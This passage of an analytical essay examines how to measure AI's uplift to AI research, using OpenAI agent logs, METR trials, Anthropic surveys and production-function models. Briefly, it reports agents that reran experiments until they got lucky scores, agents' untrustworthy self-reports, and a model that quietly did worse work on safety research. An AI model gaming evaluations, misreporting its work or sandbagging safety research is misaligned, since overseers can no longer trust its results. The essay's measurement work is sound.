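A bigger problem is that a new line of code may be worth less than an old one. AI probably speeds up low-stakes code, such as a quick plotting script, more than code that could ruin a training run. Allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate of the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. If AI also takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. But wordiness is unlikely to explain most of the rise in output. Over three quarters, output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level to 5.8 and then 8 times.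 AI was already writing most of the code during that period, and the newer models aren't much wordier than the older ones.

Some code has hardly any use. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete rewrite of a project's statistics for a single sanity check. If people choose their work sensibly, such code must have some value. Someone who produces it 25 times faster than by hand, and still thinks the hour well spent, must value it at least 1/25 as much as the code they would otherwise have written. This minimum is very low, and people don't always choose sensibly, since writing code with AI can be fun.

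But work that nobody would have done by hand can also be valuable. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years.

Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thinks this estimate relies too much on a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold, which gives an uplift of only 1.6 by the simple formula. Neither can settle the matter without Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic could help by randomly sampling a few hundred merged changes and checking after three months how many are still in use.

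### OpenAI's agent logs

OpenAI published an unusually detailed set of figures in September 2026 and updated it in November. Before June, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than humans worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday. In October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents ran for 5.7 workdays per researcher each day, and more than two-thirds of researchers had at least four agents running at once at their average daily peak.

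The median researcher's daily usage, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that a switch to more expensive models could account for part of the recent growth.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens by research phase, using Epoch AI's list. In January 2026, most went to research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction. Token counts will nearly always make planning look small, because a decision to cancel a project takes one sentence while the project's code takes thousands of lines. The small fraction is therefore only weak evidence that agents have little influence on plans. Counting decisions and recording who proposed each one would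 be a better measure.

Experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level in August 2026, in records going back to January 2025. OpenAI notes that its compute also grew significantly over the period, and researchers with more GPUs would run more experiments even without agents. The mix of experiments may also have changed. On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. The following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the difference. If those other models were smaller, the same GPUs could run more experiments.

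Running more experiments also does not necessarily mean doing more research. The agents in InnovationEval that repeated nearly identical runs until they got a lucky score would have done very well on a count of experiments.

One of OpenAI's simplest measures, the number of requests researchers post in a main internal channel for technical support, may be among its best. That number has fallen, and as far as the company knows, researchers haven't moved to another channel staffed by people. The count requires no estimates, but it covers only a small part of the work.

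### How often the agents succeed

OpenAI also used an agent to classify researchers' sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and look for evidence of whether the coding agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months, a person corrected or redirected the agent at least once. For example, if agents completed 60 of 100 such tasks and 32 of those involved an intervention, the success rate would be 60% overall but 28% counting only tasks completed without intervention.

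The November update gives rates without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI changed its method for this comparison, so the new rates don't continue the September series. They also vary widely between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Udinmwen says agents failed at inference and serving work 75% of the time, which overstates the failure rate because some of those tasks presumably succeeded after a person stepped in.

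Because success rates vary so widely between tasks, the average depends heavily on what researchers delegate. If a fifth of delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were inference code, agents would succeed 36% of the time. Raising monitoring to half of the tasks would lift the rate to 52%, even with agents no better at either job. Monitoring did grow at OpenAI in 2026, so part of the rise from 23% to 46% could be due to this shift. But researchers were also delegating more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the rate. Better agents probably account for most of the near-doubling, but the logs can't show exactly how much.

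Anthropic reports a much higher success rate, 76% in May 2026 on the most open-ended tasks staff gave Claude Code, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. The two companies' figures don't show that Anthropic's agents are twice as good, because Anthropic sorts tasks by how open-ended they are, OpenAI sorts them by how long they would take a person, and each company uses its own judge.

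### What the logs get wrong

The success rate covers only the tasks that researchers choose to give to agents. If OpenAI's researchers delegated 60% of their two-to-four-hour tasks, a success rate of 46% would mean that agents completed about 28% of all such tasks without help. As agents improve, researchers also give them harder tasks, which can hold the success rate down even while agents take over more of the work.

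The classifier can make mistakes too. When a researcher stops replying after an agent delivers its result, the researcher may be satisfied or may have given up and done the job by hand. Agents' own reports don't always help, as InnovationEval showed. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had quietly done worse work on some safety research, and this kind of failure is easy to miss in a log. Errors in estimating how long a person would have taken also put tasks in the wrong row of the table.

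OpenAI's September analysis left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Suppose 30 of 100 sessions are unclear and agents succeed in 60% of the other 70, or 42 sessions. The true success rate could then be anywhere from 42% to 72%. Unclear cases are probably most common among long, open-ended tasks, where it matters most to know whether agents succeed. A company that leaves them out should at least report how many there were, by task length and month.

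The most direct remedy is to ask the people who delegated the work. A company could pick a hundred sessions at random each month and ask the researchers a week later whether they had used the result and how long it took to check and fix. It should also sample tasks that researchers kept for themselves. With both samples, it could calculate what share of all tasks agents complete, which it can't do by counting sessions.

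### The "automated research intern"

In the same September report, OpenAI said it had met its goal, set the previous autumn, of having an automated research intern by then. It defines such an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

The definition is fairly modest. It allows people to define the task and help along the way, so the frequent interventions are consistent with it. It also doesn't require the system to have ideas, although agents may be starting to have them. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for the pretraining of GPT-6.2 Astra. The staff also complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop".

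The weak point is task length, since OpenAI's discussion of success rates covers work of up to eight hours and a few days' work is closer to 24. We can extrapolate crudely with the curve METR uses for its time horizon. If we treat the two October rates as applying to tasks of three and six hours, the curve passes 50% at about 2.4 hours and falls to 18% at 24 hours. If a little over half of successes on such tasks also need an intervention, the success rate with help would be around 40%. This estimate is rough because it rests on two data points, and longer tasks may well need more help.

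A horizon of 2.4 hours is much shorter than the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview months earlier. Part of the reason may be that METR times people who are new to the problem. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the code, 2.4 hours would correspond to between 12 and 43 hours on METR's scale, given the 5-to-18-fold gap in completion time between newcomers and maintainers. Real research tasks are also messier than test tasks and harder to finish without asking somebody a question.

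Whether OpenAI has reached its goal depends on what "can carry out" means. If a few successes are enough, it almost certainly has. At Anthropic, Claude took about two hours to find the cause of a fault that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, which would normally take two to three days. But most people would expect a supervisor to be able to hand an intern a three-day task and usually get back something usable. OpenAI's published success rates don't show that its models are this reliable, and the extrapolation suggests that they weren't yet in October.

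OpenAI could test the stronger claim by selecting 50 tasks of two to four days from its researchers' plans before anyone decides who will do them. It could then randomly assign each task to an agent or a junior researcher, allow both the same amount of supervision, and have other researchers grade the results without knowing who did the work. It would count against the claim if the agents' results were usable much less often than the junior researchers', or if supervising and repairing the agents' work took longer than doing the tasks by hand. Unclear outcomes should count as failures, since a supervisor can't use a result without knowing whether it is right.

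The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It could publish the pass mark for that one in advance.

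## Measuring how much researchers gain from AI

Agent logs record what agents did, but not how the same week would have gone without them. Measuring uplift requires both, because uplift is how many times more a researcher gets done with AI than without it. The cleanest way to measure it is a randomised trial. For each task, someone tosses a coin to decide whether the worker may use AI, then compares the average times with and without it. If workers chose for themselves, they would use AI on the tasks that suit it, and those tasks might take less time even if AI made no difference. A coin toss leaves only chance differences between the two groups of tasks, and these matter less as the number of tasks grows.

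### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 with 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and it had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs and features they wanted to work on anyway, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. METR paid them $150 an hour.

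It was important to fix the list of tasks before the coin toss. Some earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or pull requests, which can rise with AI even if nobody gets more done. Others had used artificial exercises. In one, developers with AI built a very basic web server 56% faster than those without it, but AI models had probably been trained on a lot of similar code.

METR measured the percentage change in time:

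S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

Over 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, S was +19%, so AI made the developers slower. The raw times differed by 34%, but the developers' forecasts suggested that the tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, and correcting for this reduced the difference to 19%.

The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the study, they still thought it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the design of the trial, predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers misjudged the effect of AI in particular, though they weren't bad at estimating in general. Their forecasts of how long tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

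Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, but spent 9% of it reviewing and cleaning up AI output and another 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, including unreliable AI, the size of the projects and the developers' familiarity with them.

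An expert working on a huge codebase they have known for years is close to the hardest case for AI to speed up, and the models METR tested are now very old. So we can infer little from the 19% result about a machine learning researcher in late 2026. The 39-point gap between the effect people believed AI had on their speed and the effect METR measured is more worrying, because most published uplift figures still rely on people's own estimates.

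### When people refused to work without AI

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. This time, the returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considers both figures unreliable and probably too low.

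The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some of the keenest AI users declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Among the developers who did join, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, saying, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

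This kind of selection can badly skew a trial's result even if the coin used to assign tasks is fair. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine of them take two hours with or without AI, and the tenth takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total time by 47%, from 38 hours to 20. If the developer leaves the tenth task out of the trial, the results will show no difference between working with and without AI.

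METR's data contain some evidence of this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. They presumably expected even larger savings on the tasks they held back.

Some developers also didn't finish the tasks they were randomly assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to say how long any single task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

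The refusals are some evidence of a large uplift, since people turned down paid work to avoid giving up AI. They aren't proof, because the developers in the first trial also liked AI, even though it was slowing them down. Some said that it made the work take less effort, which is a good reason to want AI but doesn't mean they got more done.

### Trials closer to research

No published trial seems to have compared people doing original machine learning research with and without current agents. The closest is a small study by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), *Life After Benchmark Saturation*. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers in machine learning and the social sciences. Each person attempted five papers with OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, and five with only ordinary web search. Every paper had at least one attempt of each kind.

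Sessions without an agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with one. That is probably an underestimate, because five of the 25 sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit, while none of those with an agent did. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything after a person had started it. The study timed whole sessions, so a researcher who did something else while the agent ran would have saved much more than half of their working time.

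The table converts the results of these trials into uplift, so a figure below 1 means that AI slowed people down.

| Trial | AI tools from | Uplift | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 16 developers | Early 2025 | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| METR follow-up, 10 returning developers | Late 2025 | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| METR follow-up, 47 new developers | Late 2025 | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |
| Nadgir and colleagues, 5 researchers | 2026 | 2.11 | Not comparable |

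The last row isn't simply the next point on a trend, because reproducing a stranger's paper is very different from fixing a bug in a project one has maintained for years. Agents are also especially good at reproducing papers, as their near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench show. The five participants ran the study themselves, knew which condition they were in, and had no verified answers for checking most of their results. Still, setting up somebody else's code is part of research, and halving the time it takes is very useful.

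A trial that measures only the time until a task is finished can also miss problems that appear later. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a simple web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students then had to extend the game without the agent, most of the agent users' advantage disappeared. The students were using an old model, GPT-4.1, on a toy project, but researchers also need to understand their code, particularly when a result looks wrong.

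### The fourfold survey

Surveys cost much less than trials and don't require anyone to work without AI. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much output with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. In the company's 2025 staff survey, people had reported a 50% gain. Anthropic thinks the true figure in March was somewhat below four, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or what the question meant, but it finds the overall claim plausible.

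Redwood Research's main objection to the fourfold figure was that it could mean several things, and that Anthropic's first report of the poll gave almost no details. Taken literally, fourfold productivity would mean that Anthropic did as well with AI as it would without AI if all its technical staff worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research calls this kind of speed-up serial labour acceleration, and its best guess was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone. It also believed that Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4.

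Anthropic's statements give some support to this view. The company wrote that AI would double its overall pace of progress only if the uplift were roughly ten times what it observed, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research calculates that a 5.3-fold serial acceleration would be enough. So either Anthropic uses a very different model of research, or it doesn't take the 4-fold figure literally either. If Redwood Research believed that figure was a true serial acceleration, it would bring its forecast for automated coding forward from four years away to about 1.3.

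The objection to a literal reading is convincing. The 1.55 figure is much less secure, because it is a guess that Redwood Research itself describes as imprecise and low-confidence. It is also lower than Kwa's later estimate of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though close to the 1.6 that follows from Rush's more sceptical assumptions.

METR had other complaints about an earlier survey, which Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. In a review published in May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk level because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Previous METR research had also shown that calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. By METR's account, Anthropic's surveys for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents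 each, so a single answer could move a percentage by more than five points. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but on the basis of other evidence.

The March poll was large enough to fix the first problem, but a larger sample doesn't correct an error that most people make in the same direction. If METR had asked a thousand developers in 2025 instead of 16, it would probably have got a very precise but wrong estimate, because most developers thought AI had sped them up when it hadn't.

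### One engineer, five answers

Even a researcher with a perfect memory could give several correct answers to "how much more productive are you?" A simpler version of METR's example shows why. An engineer has an eight-hour day and spends an hour on each of four documents and four pull requests. AI then halves the time each pull request takes. The engineer still divides the day equally between the two tasks, so they now write four documents and eight pull requests. If the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), each extra pull request adds less value than the one before unless the engineer also writes more documents.

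**Time saved on the old tasks.** The original day's work now takes 4 + 2 = 6 hours instead of 8, so the uplift is 8 ÷ 6 = 1.33.

If the extra output is valued at what it is worth, doubling the number of pull requests raises the value of the day's work from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) = 5.7, an uplift of 1.41 rather than 2.

**The time the new tasks would have taken** without AI is 12 hours, which gives a gain of 12 ÷ 8 = 1.5. This is higher than the gain in value because it counts the extra pull requests at the full time they would have taken without AI.

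**People working faster.** The engineer would have to do everything 1.41 times as fast to produce the same value without AI, writing 5.7 documents and 5.7 pull requests a day. This speedup is called the serial acceleration. It equals the gain in value here only because the engineer never waits. If a project takes four days of work and six days of training runs, someone who works twice as fast finishes it in eight days instead of ten. Their serial acceleration is 2, but they complete only 1.25 times as many projects, unless they start another one while they wait.

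**More people working in parallel.** The employer could also hire more engineers. They would have to coordinate, and some work can't be divided, so a second engineer adds less than the first. If each additional engineer adds half as much as the first, it takes 1.83 engineers to match one engineer with AI, because 1 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 1.41.

These answers are fairly close together because AI has only doubled the speed of one task. The table also includes a case in which AI makes pull requests seven times as fast.

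| What the engineer reports | Pull requests 2× as fast | Pull requests 7× as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on old tasks | 1.33 | 1.75 |
| Value of output | 1.41 | 2.65 |
| Working faster (serial) | 1.41 | 2.65 |
| Time the new tasks would have taken | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| More people (parallel) | 1.83 | 4.3 |

In the last column, an engineer could truthfully answer "four times" yet produce only 2.65 times as much value. Anthropic tried to prevent this by asking about projects that people would have worked on even without AI. But a project can involve very different tasks once AI is available, and METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys were thinking of their new tasks.

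METR tried to separate speed from value in its own survey. Between February and April 2026, it asked 349 technical workers one question about speed and three about value. About a fifth of them were researchers outside universities, and over a third were academics or doctoral students. The median answer was 3 for speed and between 1.4 and 2 for value. Reducing Anthropic's 4 by the same proportion would give an uplift in value of roughly 1.9 to 2.7. This estimate is crude, since the two groups differ and most of METR's respondents had never used Mythos Preview, but it seems a more reasonable reading of the poll than either 4 or 1.55.

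The respondents still mixed up some of the questions. One was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them, and another was how long they would have needed to produce equally valuable work alone. The first should usually give a higher number, because copies have to coordinate, but METR found no clear sign of this. METR also examined seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could check public work by two of them, and concluded that both were overstating the value.

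METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial to distrust their impressions, or overcorrected. METR (2026) also used the Claude Code logs of seven of its technical staff to estimate time savings factors of between 1.5 and 13 for the tasks they did with AI. METR treats these factors as a soft upper limit on uplift, because people choose tasks that suit the agent and wouldn't have done all of them by hand.

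### Asking better questions

A survey question should name the tasks. Instead of asking researchers how productive they feel, a company could pick three tasks at random from each person's records for the past week and ask:

- how many hours they spent on it, including writing prompts, waiting and checking
- how many hours it would have taken with search engines but no generative AI
- whether they would have done it at all without AI, and if not, how much of their usual work they would have given up for it

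The second question specifies the comparison because otherwise one researcher may imagine working with no AI, and another with last year's model. The third separates useful new work from work that people do only because it has become easy. METR also recommends asking managers and in-house productivity researchers, who may be better able to judge the value of a team's work.

Companies can check researchers' answers about hours. METR (2026) notes that converting agents' abilities into a research speedup requires data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, from sources such as editor logs or screen recordings. Researchers could forecast how long each task will take before starting it, and the company could then compare the forecasts with the logs. This comparison won't show how long a task would have taken without AI, so to estimate that, the company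 needs people to do at least a few tasks without it.

Suppose researchers forecast that their tasks would take three hours each by hand, and the tasks take 1.5 hours each with AI. This suggests an uplift of 3 ÷ 1.5 = 2. The company also has the researchers do a random selection of similar tasks without AI, and these take 3.6 hours each. The researchers underestimated the manual work by a sixth, so a better estimate of the uplift is 3.6 ÷ 1.5 = 2.4. If the manual tasks had taken only 2.4 hours each, the estimate would be 2.4 ÷ 1.5 = 1.6.

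Such a trial can be small if the effect is large. METR's 2025 trial used 246 tasks and gave a range of roughly 17% either side of the estimate. If tasks at an AI company vary about as much, a trial with about 60 tasks would give a range of about 1.5 to 2.7 around a true uplift of 2. That range is wide, but it would rule out both no effect and a fourfold speedup on such tasks.

The tasks must be ones that people will still do by hand, such as reproducing a published result, running a standard evaluation or analysing a finished experiment. The organisers should choose the tasks, so that nobody can hold back those that suit AI. They should also set a time limit and report how many attempts reach it. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 16 people who run such studies, suggests remedies including standard task libraries and tracking versions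 of the evaluation setup. These would make it easier to repeat a trial when a new model comes out. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that fewer people drop out. It has also considered randomising people instead of tasks, so that each participant uses AI for everything or for nothing. This stops participants from choosing tasks according to whether they can use AI, but even fewer people may agree to take part, and the results are less precise.

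For longer projects, banning AI is probably no longer realistic. A company could instead randomly assign either its newest model or last year's, which far fewer people would refuse. If projects went 1.4 times as fast with the newer model, that would measure only one year's improvement, not the whole uplift since 2021. But by repeating the comparison with every new model, the company could learn how quickly the gain is growing without asking anyone to remember what work was like before AI.

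## Calculating the speedup that an automated share implies

When a trial isn't possible, we can estimate uplift from three numbers: the share of the work that AI speeds up, how much faster that share goes, and how much faster everything else goes. Companies publish the share far more often than the speedups, so most of these estimates rely on assumed speedups.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a job used to take a week, and AI makes a fraction f of it s times as fast. That part now takes f/s weeks, and the rest still takes 1 − f. The overall speedup S is the old time divided by the new time:

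S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which also explains why AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speedup produced only a 1% saving. If AI does 90% of the job ten times as fast, the week's work takes 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 weeks, so S is about 5.3. The 10% that AI doesn't do now takes up more than half of the remaining time. Even if AI were infinitely fast, S would only reach 10.

The calculation also works when different parts of the work have different speedups. For example, Anthropic rates 26% of its AI R&D as led by Claude. This example treats that figure as a share of time and assumes that the Claude-led work goes ten times as fast as before AI, while the other 74% goes 1.5 times as fast. Both speedups are invented.

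S = 1 / (0.26/10 + 0.74/1.5) ≈ 1.9

If Claude did its 26% instantly, S would rise only to 2.0. If the work Claude doesn't lead went no faster than before, S would be 1.3, and if it went twice as fast, S would be 2.5. The 26% share therefore matters less here than the speed of the other work. The 1.9 is close to the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic only by coincidence, because uplift and acceleration measure different things.

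The share f must also be a share of the hours worked before AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes Anthropic's index as weighted by staff time, which presumably means time in 2026. If so, a week of today's work would have taken 0.26 × 10 + 0.74 × 1.5 = 3.7 weeks without AI. This higher figure counts new tasks as well as old ones, so it probably overstates the gain in value.

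### When the law misleads

Amdahl's law adds up the times of steps done one after another, so it can give the wrong speedup when steps overlap. Suppose a team spends four days writing an evaluation while a model trains for six days. The project takes six days. Making the writing ten times as fast saves no time, but the law gives a speedup of 1.6 because it counts ten days of work. Making the training 1.5 times as fast cuts the project to four days, which is a speedup of 1.5, but the law gives only 1.25.

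People can also move to the slow step. The Next Web reports that human code review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more code, which the company called a textbook example of Amdahl's law. But engineers who no longer write code can review it. If coding and review each took five days and coding becomes ten times as fast, the total falls from 10 days to 5.5, a speedup of 1.8. If the coders then help with review and halve the time it takes, the total falls to three days, a speedup of 3.3.

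Teams can also replace slow work with work that AI has made fast. A team that once spent a week arguing over which of three designs to build can now have agents build all three, which shortens the argument even though AI hasn't sped up arguing. The ceiling in Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − f), therefore holds only if the team keeps doing the same tasks in the same proportions.

### Adding compute

Faster workers still have to wait for experiments, as Hugging Face's team did when it tested document masking. Economists handle this with a production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields. The usual choice for AI research has a constant elasticity of substitution:

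R = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

R is research input, K is compute for experiments, L is labour by people and AI, and a is the weight on compute. The formula is a kind of average of compute and labour, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, sets how well one can replace the other. At σ = 0 neither can replace the other, just as extra drivers can't make up for a shortage of cars. At σ = 1 the formula becomes K^a × L^(1 − a). When σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping unless compute grows too, a limit that doesn't apply when σ is above 1.

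Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays fixed, and AI makes labour four times as productive. If σ is 1, research input rises by a factor of 4^0.5 = 2.0. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the factor is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6.

| Elasticity σ | Labour × 4 | Labour × 100 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 32 |
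| 1 | 2.0 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 2.3 | 35 | No limit |

At today's levels of uplift, most of these elasticities give similar answers. They diverge only when labour has grown enormously, so a company's experience so far is weak evidence about which one is right. The result also depends on the weights. With σ at 1 but a weight of only one-third on labour, quadrupling labour gives a speedup of 1.6, the same as with equal weights and σ at 0.5.

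In reality compute isn't fixed. Kwa notes that it is tripling every year, which at a weight of 0.45 raises research input about 1.6-fold a year without any help from AI. Over two years, Kwa calculates, eight times the compute and a researcher uplift of 3.5 would together make AI R&D 5.1 times as fast. Only a factor of about two would come from the uplift, and so count towards Anthropic's safety threshold. (The elasticity Kwa used to interpret Anthropic's code counts is a different one, between coding and other research work.)

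### From research input to progress

More research input speeds up progress, but a one-off increase wears off. A standard model of innovation gives the growth rate of technology, A, as

growth rate = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated work, such as two teams finding the same trick. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If both exponents are 1, doubling R initially doubles the growth rate of A. By the time A has doubled, the growth rate is back to its old level, and R must double again to restore the faster pace.

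Ideas get harder to find because each one can be found only once, and researchers tend to pick the easy ones first. Tadepalli gives two examples from language models: removing duplicated text from the training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data, neither of which can produce the same gains again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing steadily.

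AI progress comes from larger training runs as well as better algorithms. Redwood Research guesses that algorithms account for about two-thirds of progress, and gives labour a weight of 0.55 with σ at 1. Four times as much labour would then speed up algorithmic research by a factor of 4^0.55, or about 2.15, and AI progress as a whole by 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75. Redwood Research also considers labour weights of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would speed up overall progress by factors of 1.3 and 2.1.

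AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips if each improvement raised research productivity by more than enough to offset new ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues test this using Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By their figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The next doubling needs twice the research effort, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, which compounds to roughly 1.5 times over 4.5 points. This is short of the required doubling, though they think the feedback is getting stronger. The 9% comes from reported productivity gains among engineers, so it has all the problems of those reports.

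### The dispute over the elasticity

Whether such a loop could run far on a fixed stock of chips depends heavily on σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rose by 2.58%. That makes σ 2.58, so labour and compute would be good substitutes.

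In a second version, they assumed that the number of experiments near the size of the largest models is what matters, and the estimate dropped to −0.10. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because they use prices that moved in opposite directions. A unit of compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while an experiment near the frontier became more expensive because the models grew so fast. Companies meanwhile shifted their spending towards compute. If compute is priced per unit, this shift means that compute was replacing labour, but if it is priced per frontier experiment, the shift means that labour was a poor substitute for compute.

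The data don't show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute by company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of possible frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Denain and Wu's figure of 9.6% for final training runs suggests a very different ratio, although the definitions may not match exactly. Using the wrong ratio would distort the estimate only if the true ratio changed over time.

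In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argued in 2025 that compute would be a bottleneck. They pointed out that, of the software fields they had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each at three- to fourfold a year. They had no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they cited one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that value, they wrote, a software-only acceleration would fizzle out before efficiency had improved tenfold. They also noted that decades of automating programming had sped up research only modestly.

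Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, accepts that limited compute would slow progress but finds plausible ways around it. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) replies that the bottleneck argument extrapolates the manufacturing estimates over several orders of magnitude, though they come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter. When eight AI researchers were asked what would happen if all their colleagues were as good as the best one, their median answer was that progress would be six times faster.

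Davidson's best argument is that more efficient algorithms let a laboratory run more experiments of a given capability on the same chips. If only near-frontier experiments counted, progress should have slowed over the past decade, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. It did not slow, which is good evidence against σ near zero. His other main argument, that a ceiling below ten times today's speed is implausible, relies more on judgement. He estimates that σ is between about 0.83 and 1, which would let an acceleration get well under way before compute stopped it.

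There seems to be no better measurement from 2026. Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, but he borrows that value from an Epoch AI model of the economy, and he counts the compute that AI workers run on rather than the compute that experiments need. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* sets σ at 1 and gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. This cuts the return to research labour to about a third of its previous value, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration even without a hard ceiling.

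Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps with AI supplying the labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to estimate σ. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research input by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1, and few managers could tell those apart. Asking about ten times the researchers would be better, because research input would rise by a factor of 1.8 or 3.2, although managers have no experience of such a large increase.

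### Why the last few percent matter

Amdahl's law shows how much can depend on a small remainder of human work.

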